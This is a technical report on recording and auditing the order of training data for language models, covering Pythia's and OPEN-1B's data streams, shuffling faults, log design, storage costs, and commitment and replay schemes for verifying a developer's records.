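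These numbers can't be matched to text without the data files. Sequence 6 is the seventh sequence when the program goes through the files in their listed order, and the indices file's name includes the seed, the epoch and the number of sequences but nothing about the text. The program starts its generator from the seed plus the epoch number, so a run with seed 5 has the same shuffle in its second epoch as a run with seed 6 has in its first, if both have the same number of sequences.

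Pythia's preshuffled files need no index, since the tokens are already in their intended training order. With 1,024 sequences per step, and steps, items and entries all counted from 0, item j of step k is entry 1024k + j. For example, item 5 of step 1,000 is entry 1,024,005. The checkpoint labelled 1,000 contains the weights after steps 0 to 999, so this entry is in the first batch the model trains on after that checkpoint.

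### OPEN-1B's data stream

For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues define all the training text as one series of packed sequences, which they call windows and number W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. Each window has 4,097 tokens. Three random-number generators determine what goes into the windows.

| Generator | Starts from | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | The seed | Which source supplies the next document |
| Shard order | The seed, the source's name and the epoch | The order of the files within a source |
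| Document order | The seed, the source's name, the epoch and the shard | The order of the documents within a file |

The program converts the source's name into a number with SHA-256. By default, Python's built-in hash function gives different results for the same text each time the program starts, so using it would give every machine a different shuffle.

The mix generator must account for sources having very different document lengths. Proof-Pile-2, a collection of scientific and mathematical text, makes up 8% of OPEN-1B's tokens, and its documents average 6,743 tokens, compared with 1,252 for DCLM-Baseline. If the generator picked Proof-Pile-2 for 8% of documents, that source would supply far more than 8% of the tokens. Donaghy and colleagues therefore divide each source's token share by its average document length, which gives Proof-Pile-2 about 1.6% of the draws and DCLM-Baseline about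 72%.

The program defines the windows before dividing them among devices. Each step takes the next block of consecutive windows and assigns window Wₘ to device m mod R, where R is the number of devices. If a batch contains W₀ to W₅, device 0 gets W₀, W₂ and W₄ when there are two devices, and W₀ and W₃ when there are three, but the batch contains the same six windows in both cases. In an ordinary loader, according to Donaghy and colleagues, each device has its own generator and its own portion of the files, so changing the number of devices changes the batches.

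Finding the windows for a given step takes slightly more work than with Pythia, because OPEN-1B's batch size changed twice. A batch held 768 windows until the run had consumed 4 billion tokens, 1,152 until 360 billion and 2,304 after that. Rounding each phase up to a whole number of steps gives 1,272, 75,446 and 4,239 steps, which add up to the published total of 80,957. For a step k in the middle phase, counted from 0, the first window is therefore

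768 × 1,272 + 1,152 × (k − 1,272)

Step 43,737 starts at window 49,896,576. A reader who assumed 1,152 windows per step from the beginning would start 488,448 windows too late.

The program saves the number of documents used from each source, the epoch of each source, the exact state of the mix generator and any tokens left over from the last window, so that it can resume after a crash. Packing is continuous, so if the program lost 100 leftover tokens, every later window would begin 100 tokens further on and would not match the original.

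Each time the run restarted, it went back to the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps. Donaghy and colleagues compared hashes from the repeated steps with those from the first attempt to confirm that the restart had worked. This tests the saved state under real conditions, but only for the steps that ran twice.

### A 32-byte record for each microbatch

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) proposes a log for repeating part of a training run with certain documents removed. The program writes one 32-byte record for every microbatch.

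| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the ordered document identifiers | 8 | Checks a separately stored list |
| Random seed | 8 | Repeats any random choices during the microbatch |
| Learning rate | 4 | Gives the value that the program applied |
| Step | 4 | Links the microbatch to an update |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Helps to check the shape of the data |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
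| Checksum (CRC32) | 4 | Detects accidental damage to the record |

The record doesn't contain the document identifiers themselves. A microbatch may hold several examples, each with an identifier of its own, and these would not fit into a fixed eight-byte field. The tag is a shortened hash of the identifiers in order. Given a list, a program can check that the tag matches, but nobody can work backwards from the tag to the list. X therefore stores the full identifiers and a full-length hash in a separate file. (X calls this file a manifest, but it records the order of use, unlike a dataset manifest.)

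X computes a SHA-256 hash of each complete file. Before using the log, it checks these hashes, the record lengths, the checksums and whether the tags match the identifiers. It doesn't rely on the short tag for security, and the checksum doesn't protect against deliberate changes because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum.

A strength of the design is that X's program writes the plan before training and the log during training, so any disagreement between them shows that something went wrong in between. X tested it on only one GPU at a time, which is its main limit. The record has no fields for which device was used, whether a step was a repeat, or whether the program applied the update. A run on many devices with several restarts would need all three.

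### How workers and devices change the order

Training programs usually have several workers fetching and preparing data in parallel, which can change the order of the data even when the seed stays the same. Mittal, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale*, found this problem in the software that Uber used to train recommendation models. The workers took blocks of data from one queue and put the results into another. The seed controlled the order in the first queue, but the order in the second depended on which worker finished first. A slow network connection or the operating system's scheduling could swap two blocks. The problem got worse as the team added workers to speed up training.

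Their fix gives each worker its own pair of queues. The program hands out blocks and collects results in the same fixed rotation, so a faster worker can't change the order. The team also replaced an older random-number tool that behaved unpredictably when several parts of the system restarted it.

Before the repair, two runs with identical settings differed by about 0.5% in mean average precision, a score for how well a model ranks relevant items above irrelevant ones. Afterwards they differed by about 0.13%. Mittal and colleagues made other changes to stabilise training at the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new queues. They studied recommendation models trained on tables of data, and didn't report how many batches had changed. The result is still good evidence that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee a fixed order. With the old queues, the order depended on delays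 that nobody had recorded, so an outsider could never have recalculated the batches.

OLMo-core avoids this race by giving worker 0 the first batch, worker 1 the second and so on, then collecting the batches in turn. Levanter, the training library behind the Marin models, aims to produce the same batches in the same order on any number of machines, according to its *Data Loader Design*. Levanter can also start training while it is still preparing the data. In this mode it can't shuffle the whole collection, so it shuffles one stretch of sequences at a time. Two runs with the same data and seed will therefore have different orders if one shuffled in stretches and the other shuffled everything at once, or if their stretches had different lengths.

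### Restarts, skipped updates and altered settings

When an OLMo-core run restarts, the program reads the checkpoint to get the seed, the epoch and the number of tokens already used. If someone has entered a different seed, the program prints a warning and keeps the old one. It also compares the dataset's fingerprint with the saved one and stops if they differ, unless the user has switched this check off. If the method for calculating fingerprints has changed since the run began, as it might after a software update, the program skips the comparison and only prints a warning.

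A new batch size can also cause repeats. On a restart, OLMo-core takes the number of tokens already used, divides it by the new batch size, and rounds down. Suppose a run completes ten batches of four sequences and restarts with batches of twelve. Forty divided by twelve rounds down to three, so the program resumes after the first 36 sequences and delivers the last four again. Without a restart, the program allows the batch size to change only by a whole-number factor, and to increase only at steps where no data would repeat or be skipped.

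The settings in MaxText's fingerprint are the sequence length, the number format and the tokeniser. The sequence length matters because it affects which text each sequence number refers to. For example, if two files have ten tokens each and sequences are four tokens long, each file gives two sequences and the program discards the file's last two tokens. Sequence 2, counted from 0, is then the start of the second file. If sequences are three tokens long, each file gives three, and sequence 2 is still in the first file. The order "2, 0, 3, 1" would therefore refer to different text in each case. Changing the order of the files would also change which text it refers to.

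Skipped updates, such as those caused by abnormal gradients at steps 1,782 and 43,737 of the OPEN-1B run, are harder to see because the data order stays correct. A log has to record them and distinguish them from updates in which no sequence contributed to the loss, which could happen if a filter like the one in MaxText set the loss to zero for a whole batch. X points out that the AdamW optimiser can still change the weights when the gradient is zero, because it applies its running averages and shrinks the weights slightly at each step. A skipped update leaves both the weights and the running averages unchanged.

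Differences in batch size are also why Ettin's published steps are exact only between checkpoints. If one model takes two sequences per step and another takes four, step 2 refers to different text for each, even though both read the same stream. The numbering also restarts at 1 in each of the three training phases, so "step 500" could mean any of three batches. The dataset card from JHU CLSP lists roughly 200,000 steps for the first phase, yet its example looks up step 590,532 in that phase. A researcher would have to ask the developers which counting unit applies.

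### Errors in Pythia's published order

Researchers have found more faults in Pythia than in other releases because it is the most widely studied model family with a public data order. Some of these faults concern the data files. In *Sequence "packing" logic*, a discussion on the platform that hosts the data, pietrolesci noticed that a sample of the packed sequences had no separators between documents. Lesci and colleagues likewise describe the sequences as runs of 2,049 tokens with no end-of-document token. Without separators, a researcher can rebuild a batch exactly but may not know where one document ends and the next begins.

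Another user merged the files of a deduplicated version and tried to view a batch. The script stopped with an error because the merged file's 207,170,414,058 tokens don't divide evenly into the 2,049-token sequences it requires. The user found that the entries varied in length, so the file had apparently not gone through the packing step.

Lesci and colleagues note that the second, partial pass of the deduplicated runs contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences, because the text is split in different places. Hashing whole sequences to find repeats could therefore miss most of them, which is one reason to log documents as well as sequences.

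The most serious doubt concerns pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model with 2.8 billion weights. Lesci and colleagues left this size out of their results after finding a possible mismatch between the model's checkpoints and the data order. Its name and documentation imply that it trained on the deduplicated Pile in the same order as the other deduplicated models.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a model's training is related to a published data order. Language models tend to assign slightly higher probability to text from late in training than to text from early on, so the test checks whether the probability a model assigns to training sequences rises with their position in the order. If the developer shuffled the data properly and the model is independent of that order, any relation should be due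 to chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two models with 6.9 billion weights against the training order for the deduplicated Pile. The model trained on the deduplicated Pile showed a clear relation to that order, while the model trained on the standard Pile showed almost none. The same comparison could reveal that a model was trained on the wrong version of a dataset.

Researchers tracing the origins of open models found that pythia-2.8b-deduped may not have trained on the same data as the other deduplicated models. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an independent attempt to settle the question by training the model again. The experimenter started from the published weights at step 0, before any training, and trained copies on the standard Pile and on the deduplicated Pile. The software versions matched the original run, but the experimenter had 8 or 16 graphics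 processors instead of the original 64, so each processor had to work through several microbatches before every update to keep the batch at 1,024 sequences. The table shows how far each copy's weights ended up from the published ones, with smaller numbers meaning a closer match.

| Processors | Microbatches per processor per step | Distance, standard Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
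| 16 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

The copy trained on the standard Pile was closer to the published weights every time, but no copy matched them exactly, and the number of microbatches made a bigger difference than the choice of dataset. A likely cause is that computers round after each addition, so the same gradients added in different groups give slightly different totals. These differences build up from step to step. The experimenter reports only one result for each setting, so it is unclear how much the distances would vary by chance.

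To strengthen the finding, the experimenter repeated the comparison on a control, pythia-70m-deduped, a small model that nobody suspected of having been trained on the wrong data. This time the deduplicated Pile gave the closer match, with a distance of 113.34 after 1,000 steps against 121.67 for the standard Pile. Further evidence came from an older upload of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which came from a separate training run in two versions. At all four checkpoints compared, the suspect model's weights were more similar to the standard version than to the deduplicated one. The experimenter thinks the datasets were most likely mixed up, and calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive".

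The attempt was less successful at establishing the order within a dataset. The rule that item j of step k is entry 1024k + j assumes that the training program read the preshuffled file from front to back. The experimenter trained the small model once that way and once after shuffling the sequences a second time. After 128 steps, the distances from the published weights were 3.93 and 3.89, too close to show which method the developers used. Training on data that had not been preshuffled gave a distance of 5.14, so comparing weights can still expose a large error in the data.

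The published checkpoints also had faults. The experimenter found five generations of uploads for the 2.8-billion-parameter size. In the third, every checkpoint was a copy of the final checkpoint from an older generation. In the fourth, all the checkpoints of the standard model were identical. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, was correcting the corrupt files when the experimenter published the results.

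Two smaller models in the Pythia family, which Biderman and colleagues began, also had misleading names. Until late February 2026, the download pages for pythia-14m and pythia-31m offered models trained on the deduplicated Pile instead of the standard one. This affects *PolyPythias*, which compared runs with different seeds. For these two sizes, the run with seed 0 used deduplicated data and the other nine used standard data, so any difference between seed 0 and the rest might come from the data rather than the seed.

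Three early Pythia models also have confusing step labels. They trained for 71,500 steps with batches twice as large as those in the later release. The developers doubled the step numbers to make the models easier to compare, so the checkpoint labelled 1,000 comes from step 500. The label still matches the amount of data, since 500 batches of 2,048 sequences contain as many sequences as 1,000 batches of 1,024. But anyone who used the rule to find a single batch would get only half of it.

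### Marin's faulty shuffle

The order of the training data can cause problems even if the developer knows it exactly. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports a case from Marin, an open project that trained a model with 32 billion weights. Near the end of the run, the team began a cooldown, a final phase in which developers lower the learning rate and switch to higher-quality data. The training loss then underwent what the team calls a "phase shift", which they traced to the linear congruential generator that shuffled the data.

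This method calculates the shuffled order with a formula. For N sequences, place i receives sequence (a × i + b) mod N, where a and b are fixed numbers and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. If a and N have no common factor greater than 1, every sequence appears exactly once. The program can immediately calculate which sequence belongs in any place without storing an index file. The weakness is that the sequence number changes by the same amount, mod N, from one place to the next.

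Suppose there are twelve sequences, with web text in 0 to 5 and mathematics in 6 to 11. If a is 5 and b is 0, the order is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7, which mixes the two fairly well. If a is 11 instead, the order is 0, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and the model gets six mathematics sequences in a row. Something similar on a larger scale could explain a sudden change in the loss, although the Marin team's account doesn't give the exact mechanism.

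The team switched to a Feistel shuffle, which also calculates each place directly. It splits the place number into two halves, changes one half using a scrambled version of the other, swaps them and repeats this several times. Each round is reversible, so two places can't receive the same sequence, but neighbouring places no longer receive sequences a constant distance apart. The team says this fixed the shift in the loss completely.

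The first cooldown had also contained contaminated mathematics data, and the second used a better mathematics mix. Marin's retrospective lists both the new shuffle and the new mix as changes in the second cooldown, so that cooldown's results alone can't separate their effects. A log that gave the source of every sequence would have let the team check whether the mixture changed when the loss did. A poor shuffle also weakens the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, because the test calculates its error rate assuming a random order.

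Marin's retrospective also gives an example of the abandoned attempts that a log has to mark. After the loss became unstable, the team went back to step 80,000 and tried several repairs, some of which ran to about step 82,000. They discarded these attempts, changed the model's design and continued from step 80,000 again. Several different batches could therefore be logged as "step 81,000", but only one contributed to the final model.

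### What the log should contain

The training loop should write the log when it passes a batch to the model. Workers prepare batches in advance, and a crash throws away any still waiting, so a log written by the workers would include data that the model never received. The following fields would reveal the failures described above.

| Field | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Attempt number and starting checkpoint | Repeated or abandoned steps, as in Marin |
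| Training phase, step and batch size | Ambiguous step numbers, as in Ettin and the early Pythia models |
| Device, microbatch and position | A change in the number of devices or the division of work |
| Sequence number and hash of its tokens | Batches out of order, altered files or the wrong dataset |
| Document identifiers, each with its first and last token | Split documents and missing separators |
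| Fingerprint of the manifest, settings and loading code | Changes made before a restart |
| Weight of each sequence in the loss | Sequences that a filter excluded |
| Whether the program applied the update | Skipped updates, as in OPEN-1B |
| Hash of each saved checkpoint | Corrupt or wrongly named model files |

In the example with five documents, the entry for the last sequence of step 1 would list tokens 1 to 2 of document 0 and tokens 0 to 2 of document 4. It would also give the attempt number, a weight of 1 and a note that the program applied the update.

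The program should calculate the token hash from the batch itself rather than copy it from the manifest. If a run opened the standard Pile by mistake, as pythia-2.8b-deduped probably did, a log of sequence numbers would look normal. Entry 1,024,005 would appear at step 1,000, as expected, and only the hash would show that its text was wrong.

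## Working out how much storage the records need

The size of each record depends on some of these numbers: T, the number of tokens in the run; S, the number of packed sequences; D, the number of different documents in the manifest; and R, the number of document readings, counting each reuse. Here, a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes and a terabyte (TB) is a trillion.

| Record | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
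| Seed and settings | A few thousand, however long the run |
| Order of sequences | S × 4 or S × 8 |
| Log of document numbers | R × 8 |
| Log of document hashes | R × 32 |
| Hashes in the manifest | D × 32 |
| Proof that one document is in the manifest | 32 × log₂ D, with the logarithm rounded up |
| Tokenised data | T × 2 or T × 4 |
| Plain text | About T × 4 |

The seed is by far the cheapest record, but it is useless without the exact loading code and manifest.

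### Pythia's order and its data

Pythia trained for 143,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per step, so a log of its data order has 146,432,000 entries. A four-byte number can distinguish about 4.3 billion sequences, so four bytes per entry are enough, and the whole log takes 0.59 GB.

The tokenised data is about a thousand times larger. EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* contains 20 files of 30 GB and a last one of 78.3 MB. The total matches 146,432,000 sequences of 2,049 tokens at two bytes each, or 600.078 GB, so the published data appears to stop exactly where the run did. Two bytes are enough for a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens. OPEN-1B's vocabulary is about twice that, so it needs more than two bytes per token. At four bytes each, its 400 billion tokens would take 1.6 TB.

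A developer who stores the tokens in training order needs no separate order file, but every new order requires another 600 GB copy. The ten orders for *PolyPythias* would take about 6 TB that way, compared with about 6 GB as index files.

Hashing the tokens of every batch would have added 32 bytes per step to Pythia's records, or 4.6 MB in total. An auditor could have used those hashes to confirm or rule out the possible mismatch that Lesci and colleagues found between the 2.8-billion-parameter model and its data order.

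### A run of 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a larger run trains on 15 trillion tokens, with an average of 1,000 tokens per document. That makes 15 billion document readings. A log with a 32-byte hash for each reading takes 480 GB, and one with an eight-byte number takes 120 GB. If each packed sequence has 8,192 tokens, the run has 1.83 billion sequences, and a list of eight-byte sequence numbers takes 15 GB. The text itself takes roughly 60 TB.

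The 15 GB list is enough to identify documents only if an auditor can work out what each sequence contains. If the program packs documents in the order of the manifest, the auditor can find the boundaries by adding up the manifest's token counts. If it shuffles the documents first, as Megatron does, the auditor also needs the shuffled list of documents or a way to recompute it. The shuffled list has 15 billion entries and takes another 120 GB.

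Nearly every sequence starts partway through a document, so packing cuts the documents into about R + S pieces, or 16.8 billion here. Suppose the log stores a document number (eight bytes) and the positions of the first and last tokens (four bytes each) for each piece, and a sequence number, a 32-byte hash of the tokens and a four-byte loss weight for each sequence. The log then takes about 350 GB. Fields recorded once per step, such as whether the program applied the update, add less than 1 GB. With 1,024 sequences in a batch, the program would write about 200 KB per step.

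Real logs can be larger than estimates from these formulas. X measured the logs for two short runs, each with 20,256 training examples. The log took 1.30 MB (64 bytes per example) with four examples per microbatch and 4.10 MB (203 bytes per example) with one. The 32-byte records made up about an eighth of the first log and a sixth of the second, and the separate list of identifiers took up the rest. At the same rates, a log of the 1.83 billion sequences in the larger run would take 117 to 371 GB instead of 15 GB.

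### How long documents really are

The assumed 1,000 tokens per document is reasonable for a large web collection, but averages vary widely. In Ettinger and colleagues' data pool for Olmo 3, the average is 934 tokens overall, 842 for web pages and about 9,600 for academic PDFs. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes 175.7 million Romanian documents and *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes 33.7 million in Brazilian Portuguese, both with lower averages. *SciLaD* (2025) describes 11 million scientific articles in English, which are much longer.

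| Collection | Tokens per document | Readings in 15 trillion tokens | Log of hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manacá-1B* | 596 | 25.1 billion | 805 GB |
| *Neurograf v1* | 746 | 20.1 billion | 644 GB |
| Olmo 3 pool | 934 | 16.1 billion | 514 GB |
| OPEN-1B | 1,357 | 11.1 billion | 354 GB |
| *SciLaD* | 6,246 | 2.4 billion | 77 GB |

These averages are not strictly comparable, because each tokeniser divides text differently. *Neurograf v1* avoids token counts for individual sources for this reason, and *Manacá-1B* only estimates its token count, at about four characters per token.

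The mix that Ettinger and colleagues selected from their pool would give a higher average of 1,532, but its document count is hard to interpret. They say they counted each document once, yet they report 526 million code files in the mix and only 167 million in the pool, so some of the counts must include repeats. Repeats matter here because they lengthen the log but not the manifest.

The estimate of 60 TB for the text is slightly low. Ettinger and colleagues' deduplicated web pages take 36.5 TB, or about 4.5 bytes per token, and the Romanian text takes 4.85 bytes per token. At those rates, 15 trillion tokens would need 67 to 73 TB. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* reports that a collection of 15 trillion tokens takes only 44 TB on disk, probably because the files are compressed.

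### The manifest and its proofs

If every document in the assumed run is different, the manifest needs 15 billion hashes, which take 480 GB. Keeping linked hashes of the raw file, extracted text, filtered text and tokens raises this to 1.9 TB. If the address, date, licence and other details take another 100 bytes per document, the manifest reaches 3.4 TB, far larger than the ordering log.

The manifest grows further if the developer also lists rejected documents. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 38.7 billion left when they began removing exact duplicates. Storing one 32-byte hash per document would take 8.1 TB for the full set and 1.2 TB for the smaller one. They had to hash the text of all 38.7 billion documents to find the duplicates, so a developer who uses a suitable hash function for this step could keep the hashes for the manifest with little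 extra work.

A proof that one document is in the manifest takes 34 hashes, or only 1,088 bytes. The Merkle tree has 34 levels above the leaves because 15 billion, the number of documents, lies between 2³³ (8.6 billion) and 2³⁴ (17.2 billion). Doubling the number of documents would add 32 bytes to the proof. Proving that a document is absent takes two such proofs, or about 2.2 KB. Separate proofs for all of the roughly 8,400 documents in a step of 1,024 sequences would take about 9 MB.

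Storing every hash in the tree would double the 480 GB. The developer can avoid this by keeping the leaves and leaving out the nine levels above them, from the pairs up to the groups of 512. The remaining levels take less than 1 GB. To make a proof, the program rehashes the 1,024 leaves around the document, which takes a fraction of a second.

### What compression can save

Hashes barely compress because the output of a good hash function has no patterns. Sorting the 15 billion hashes makes their first few bytes predictable, but this saves only about four of the 32 bytes per hash. A much better option is to store each hash once in the manifest and use document numbers in the log, which cuts the log from 480 GB to 120 GB with eight-byte numbers, or 75 GB with five-byte numbers.

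Numbers compress better when they are in ascending order, because a program can store the gaps between them. Suppose a batch contains sequences 812, 305, 640 and 331. Sorted, they are 305, 331, 640 and 812, and the program can store 305 followed by the gaps 26, 309 and 172. In a step that takes k sequences at random from N, the average gap is about N/k, and each entry needs at best around

log₂(N/k) + 1.4 bits

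For Pythia, N/k is 143,000, so an entry needs about 18.6 bits instead of 32, which shrinks the stored order from 0.59 GB to 0.34 GB. But sorting discards each sequence's place in the batch, so an auditor no longer knows which device or microbatch processed it. Assigning sequences differently can change the rounding when the auditor repeats the step. If the log has to keep each sequence's place, even ideal compression of a random order takes about 0.47 GB.

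The seed can replace the whole list, though ordinary compression software could never find the seed from the list. A developer could store the seed, a list of exceptions such as skipped updates, and one hash per batch. In the assumed run, the batch hashes would take only 57 MB. However, if a batch doesn't match its hash, the auditor learns that something went wrong but not which documents the model received instead.

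### What storage costs

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists prices that work out to about 2 cents per gigabyte per month for standard storage and 0.12 cents for archive storage, which is meant for rarely read data. Google's gigabyte is about 7% larger than a billion bytes, and the table accounts for this. The table covers storing one copy of each record for the assumed run and excludes charges for reading or moving it.

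| Record | Size | Standard, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | 15 GB | $3 | $0.20 |
| Document numbers | 120 GB | $27 | $2 |
| Detailed log | 350 GB | $78 | $5 |
| Document hashes | 480 GB | $107 | $6 |
| Manifest with four hashes and other details | 3.4 TB | $760 | $46 |
| Text | 60 TB | $13,400 | $800 |

Storing each document as a separate file would be expensive. According to *Amazon S3*, AWS's price page for the storage service, two of the service's archive classes add 40 kilobytes of chargeable data to every stored file. An average document in the assumed run has only about four kilobytes of text, so the added data would be about ten times the size of the text, or 600 TB for 15 billion files. Combining the documents into large files avoids this, provided the manifest records where each document starts.

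AWS also charges 0.4 cents per gigabyte to compute checksums, so checking 60 TB would cost about $240. But it computes one checksum per file, so it would not check individual documents inside a large file. Sending the full text to an auditor would cost more, about $5,000 at the 9 cents per gigabyte in one of AWS's download examples. The list of sequence numbers would fit within the free monthly allowance.

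Buying drives is another option, but Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reports that demand from AI data centres has doubled the price of both hard drives and solid-state drives. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* puts a 30 TB solid-state drive at $22,600, which at that ratio implies about $40 per terabyte for hard drives. Hard drive storage would therefore cost about $2,400 for one copy of the text and about $19 for the 480 GB log.

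### Checkpoints cost more than the log

An auditor who wants to repeat a training step needs a checkpoint as well as the data. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, so a checkpoint that stores the weight and both averages at four bytes each takes 12 bytes per weight. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is 384 GB.

In X, the log took up between 0.019% and 0.2% as much space as one checkpoint. Those percentages don't apply to pretraining, because X's runs were short and the log grows with every step while a checkpoint stays the same size. In the assumed run, the log of document hashes is larger than a single checkpoint.

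The total storage for checkpoints depends mainly on how often the developer saves them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models change during training, compares several series of public checkpoints. SmolLM3's are about 94.4 billion tokens apart. At that spacing, the assumed run would have 159 checkpoints, which would take 61 TB, about as much as the text, and cost $13,600 a year in standard storage. Pythia's regular checkpoints are only 2.1 billion tokens apart, which would mean about 7,150 checkpoints taking 2,700 TB. Keeping them would cost about $610,000 a year in standard storage or $37,000 in archive storage.

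Saving fewer checkpoints means an audit takes more computation, because the auditor has to start from the last checkpoint before the step in question. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960 tokens per second on each graphics processor. At that speed, reaching a randomly chosen step would take about 6,700 processor-hours on average with SmolLM3's checkpoint spacing and 150 with Pythia's.

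The whole 15-trillion-token run would take about 2.1 million processor-hours. Even at one dollar an hour, keeping the text and 159 checkpoints in standard storage for a year would add just over 1% to the cost of training, and the detailed log would add less than 0.01%. Storage costs are therefore a weak reason for a large developer not to keep an ordering log. They are a bigger obstacle for a university or small auditing organisation that wants its own copy of the text and checkpoints, which together take about 120 TB.

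## Checking that the records match the run

Every record described so far is the developer's own account of the training. A dishonest developer could leave out a document the model trained on, list one it never trained on, or swap one document for another. Someone who read only the files would find nothing wrong, because the hashes would match the listed documents and the steps would follow in order. To catch a false record, a checker has to compare it with something the developer can't easily change afterwards, such as a dated commitment or the trained weights.

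### Commitments before and during training

Before training starts, the developer can publish one hash that covers the manifest's Merkle root, the loading code, the settings and the seed. Somebody else, such as an auditor or a public register, has to record the date. If a newspaper later finds an embarrassing document in the training data, the developer can't remove it from the manifest without changing the hash.

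The ordering log doesn't exist yet at that point, so the developer has to commit to its entries as the program writes them. A hash chain does this by combining the hash of each new entry with the chain's previous value. With the toy rule from the Merkle tree example (3 × left + 7 × right, last two digits) and a starting value of 0, entries with the hashes 14, 36 and 52 give the chain values 98, 46 and 2. If the developer later edits the second entry and its hash becomes 37, the chain values become 98, 53 and 23. An auditor who received the value 2 after the third step would notice the change. If the developer sends the auditor the latest value every hour, they can't rewrite an entry more than an hour old without the auditor being able to tell.

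A commitment fixes what the developer claimed and when, but the claim may have been false from the start. A developer could also commit to several manifests and later reveal the most convenient one, so the register has to show every commitment made for a run.

### Replaying steps from a checkpoint

To test whether the log is true, a checker can load a checkpoint, run the next steps with the logged documents and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The one-weight model from the start of the report shows why this works. Its weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each document's target. The targets are 8 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C. Suppose the log lists A, B and C, and the developer also has an undeclared document, D, with a target of 6.

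| Documents really used | Checkpoints published | What the replay shows |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, C | 4, 5, 4.5 | B moves the weight from 4 to 2, not 5 |
| A, D, B, C | 4, 2.5, 3.25 | B moves the weight from 4 to 2, not 2.5 |
| A, C | 4, an invented value, 4 | B requires the invented value to be 2, but C then gives 3, not 4 |

In the first row the developer swapped D for B, in the second the log leaves out D, and in the third the log lists B although the model never trained on it. Replay catches all three if the checker picks the right step and can compare the weights exactly, but both conditions are hard to meet in practice.

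### Why honest replays give different weights

No retrained copy of the Pythia model matched the published weights exactly, probably because of rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different models of processor split them differently.

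Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36 gives 0.0053 if the computer rounds once and 0.01 if it rounds twice. Apple's graphics processors also replace extremely small numbers with zero, which NVIDIA's don't do by default. And different processors produce different random numbers from the same seed.

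Many training libraries have a "deterministic mode", but this only makes results repeat on the same machine with the same software. An auditor with another type of processor would still get slightly different weights. Unless the developer removes the causes of this variation, the auditor has to accept weights that are close but not identical, and the effect of a small change to the data could fall within that tolerance.

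### Proof-of-learning and its successor

An early scheme of this kind was *Proof-of-learning* (2021) by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, which was meant to settle disputes about who had trained a model. The owner keeps a transcript containing the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, and a checker retrains some of the segments between checkpoints. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a later version of the comparison, which measures the error in a segment as

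error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

where Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the published checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵᵢ is the checker's own result, and the double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. The checker accepts the segment if the error is below a limit, which has to be high enough to allow for rounding.

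Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the checker can retrain only a few segments. The checker chooses segments where the model's loss on held-out text changes suddenly or where two checkpoints are unusually far apart. Other researchers soon found ways to produce false transcripts that passed this check. Some chose starting weights that suited the result they wanted, and others constructed or rearranged data to push the weights in a chosen direction.

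Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning only had to detect cheating by someone who used less computation than the original training. The protocol for proof-of-training-data also had to work against a developer who had plenty of computing power and wanted to hide what was in the data.

Their defence against tailored starting weights and data is to make the seed depend on the data. For documents d₁ to dₐ, the developer calculates

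s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, ∘ means joining values end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, so that it is possible to run several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines the starting weights, the order of the documents, and which documents the developer holds back from training for use in later tests. A developer who edits even one character gets a new seed, and with it new starting weights and a new order. It is therefore very hard to design a document for a particular place in the run, because adding the document changes the place.

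OPEN-1B's seed, 42, doesn't offer this protection. If somebody had replaced a document with another of the same length before training, all the other documents would have kept their positions.

### Testing for recently seen text

To check every segment without retraining, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly gets better at predicting the text that it has just trained on. They measure this for a document d and weights W as

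M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

If the average loss on held-out text stays at 3.2, and the loss on a document falls from 3.2 before the segment that contains it to 3.0 afterwards, M rises from 0 to 0.2. In most segments, the rise should be largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document.

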